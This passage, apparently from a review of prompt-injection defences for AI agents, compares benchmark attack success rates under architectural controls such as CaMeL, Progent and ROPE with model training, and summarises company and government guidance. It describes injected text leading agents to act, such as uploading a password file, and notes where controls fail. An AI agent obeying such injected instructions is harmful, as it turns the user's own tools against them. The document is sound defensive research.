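| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 / 50.4 / 34.7 | 63.2 / 45.0 / 29.6 | 35.1 / 4.6 / 6.4 | 28.1 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5 / 22.6 / 16.5 | 89.5 / 4.9 / 5.9 | 47.4 / 4.6 / 7.2 | 38.6 / 0.8 / 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 / 6.9 / 8.7 | 80.7 / 0.8 / 2.1 | 50.9 / 3.1 / 2.8 | 52.6 / 1.8 / 1.8 |
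| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 / 0.3 / 1.8 | 68.4 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 50.9 / 2.8 / 1.3 | 40.4 / 0.3 / 0.5 |

In several cells, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required the adaptive attack to produce new text, but a real attacker would use whichever version worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide to the risk.

With CaMeL, neither attack succeeded in more than 1.8 per cent of cases on any model. Without a defence, the adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 1.8 to 52.4 per cent, depending on the model. A company that relies on Claude Haiku 4.5's own resistance and then switches to GPT-4o-mini to save money loses nearly all of its protection. With CaMeL, the same switch would mean fewer completed tasks but no measured loss of security. All the successful attacks against CaMeL were in the travel tasks, where Garby and colleagues had found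 that the benchmark counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack, so some may be false positives.

The bottom row, however, is the best evidence in these studies that model defences can replace architectural controls. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence let through seven of the 389 adaptive attacks. CaMeL reduced that to two, but the agent completed 17 fewer of the 57 ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues ran each test once and do not treat small differences as findings, so the difference of five attacks may be due to chance, but the loss of 17 tasks is hard to dismiss. With GPT-5.4-mini, the reminder stopped about as many adaptive attacks as CaMeL did, and the agent completed 16 more tasks. A developer with a resistant model and little to lose from a single successful attack could reasonably do without CaMeL.

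That conclusion is about CaMeL alone, and the number of tasks it lost is a poor argument against architectural controls as a group. Progent with Claude Haiku 4.5 also let through two attacks but lost only four tasks. ROPE held up much better than Progent on AgentDyn. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3 per cent of tasks there, compared with 46.7 per cent undefended, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 2.9 per cent of cases. Several of the researchers had helped to develop ROPE, but they had also helped to develop PIGuard, one of the filters that did badly, so they had interests on both sides.

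Security also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify the action from those that let outside text determine it, such as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks on the second kind of request got past three filters in 46 to 54 per cent of cases, although there were only 24 cases in this group. Under Progent, DRIFT (a similar system) and ROPE, the attack success rate did not exceed 11 per cent for any group of requests. Progent and DRIFT achieved this partly by allowing only tools that read data, which also stops the agent from doing some tasks on a to-do list. Consistent with this finding, OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to take whatever action their email needs.

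### Two controls that did not help

Nguyen and colleagues obtained a result that seems to favour model defences. They added two architectural controls to an agent that issues one shell command at a time. Both controls derive a policy from the user's request and replace any command that breaks it with a harmless placeholder. One adapts Progent's list of permitted operations. The other uses a policy that outside text cannot change, as CaMeL does, and checks where each command would send or write data. They tested each control on 200 pairings of task and attack per model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of users' tasks completed, both in per cent. They did not record completed tasks for Claude.

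| Model | No added control | CaMeL-style check | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 / 48.5 | 31.5 / 41.5 | 35.0 / 43.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 / 23.6 | 31.9 / 25.0 | 30.5 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 / 54.0 | 43.0 / 31.5 | 43.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 / 71.5 | 55.2 / 64.5 | 63.5 / 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 / – | 9.2 / – | 27.1 / – |

Neither control lowered attack success by more than chance could explain. The only clear change was a rise in attack success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Progent. A spending cap had cut that model's runs short in the main experiment, so its low starting rate may be unreliable.

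Preference training against prompt injections reduced attack success in Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models, from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model.

This is partly because the controls were only partial copies of the original designs. In the full CaMeL, the planner never reads outside text. In the partial version, the same model read the injected text and chose the next command, and the control checked that command only afterwards. Shell commands are also much harder to restrict than named tools. A rule that lets an agent edit files and install packages for the user's task will often let it do the same for an attacker.

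The scoring probably matters as well, although Nguyen and colleagues do not offer this explanation. They used a language model to judge whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and their instructions for human reviewers, which mirror the judge's, count an unsuccessful attempt as compliance. If the agent tried to upload a password file and the control blocked it, the run could still count as a successful attack. This measure captures the effect of training, which changes what the agent tries to do, but it can miss the effect of an architectural control, which acts after the attempt. A fairer comparison would count the files that actually left the system. In a sample that people checked by hand, the judge also missed 40 per cent of the runs in which the agent had complied.

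Nguyen and colleagues say that their negative result applies only to their own shell-level adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, not to every version. Their positive result comes from fixed attacks, and attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to MetaSecAlign succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that adding a policy check to a shell agent may achieve nothing, but it only weakly supports replacing that check with training.

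### What companies and public bodies recommend

The companies that train the models do not claim that training alone is enough, and their published positions have mostly moved towards architectural limits as the models have improved.

In December 2025, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that designers should focus more on deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules outside the model, than on keeping malicious text away from it. He said a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warned buyers against any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

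Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved and compared it to scams aimed at people. Its main remedy was to find attacks and train against them faster. By March 2026, its emphasis had shifted to limiting damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, and that a system should limit the damage even when manipulation succeeds. It compares the AI agent to a human customer service worker. The employer expects callers to deceive the worker now and then, so the company's software caps the refunds the worker can give. ChatGPT similarly checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, then blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent.

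OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that goes further by limiting or turning off live web access and other outside connections. The company introduced it for business customers in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. In its July work on GPT-Red, OpenAI again focused mainly on training, but it still lists layered safeguards and monitoring alongside training, and it did not withdraw the December statement in either its March or July post.

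Anthropic's argument has changed in a similar way. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and looked forward to agents that could do valuable work without significant risk from it. In May 2026, *How we contain Claude across products* separated the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the potential damage grows with each new permission. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected a year earlier.

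If this is typical, better models will not make limits unnecessary, because companies will respond to the added safety by giving agents more access. Willison's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), a commentary on the post, quotes its example of a hard boundary, which is that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whoever or whatever is at fault. By contrast, Anthropic uses a classifier by default to approve actions in Claude Code, so the company is tightening limits on what the agent can reach while loosening the approval of its actions.

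From the start, Google has favoured combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) sets out this combination and asks that agents have limited powers, observable actions and a human in charge. Willison found this less strict than the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, under which untrusted text must never be able to trigger a consequential action. Google has since become firmer, stating in its October 2026 guidance on website tools that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the company also wants infrastructure to enforce strict limits, and recommends automated tests of these safeguards whenever a developer changes the prompt or the model. Such tests would catch the loss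 of protection to be expected from AutoDojo's results when a company switches to a weaker model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The document says that agent security should not rely on detection alone, and that deterministic controls may not balance security and usefulness on their own. It recommends adding classifiers to those controls. It overstates CaMeL's reliability by saying that the system always tracks where each piece of data came from. Choi and colleagues reported the next month that a programming error had made CaMeL lose track of where data came from.

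The US government had not yet taken a side when it asked for input in January 2026. Hansen reports in MeriTalk that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, requested information about least privilege, patching and ways to undo an agent's actions, with answers due by 9 March. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system.
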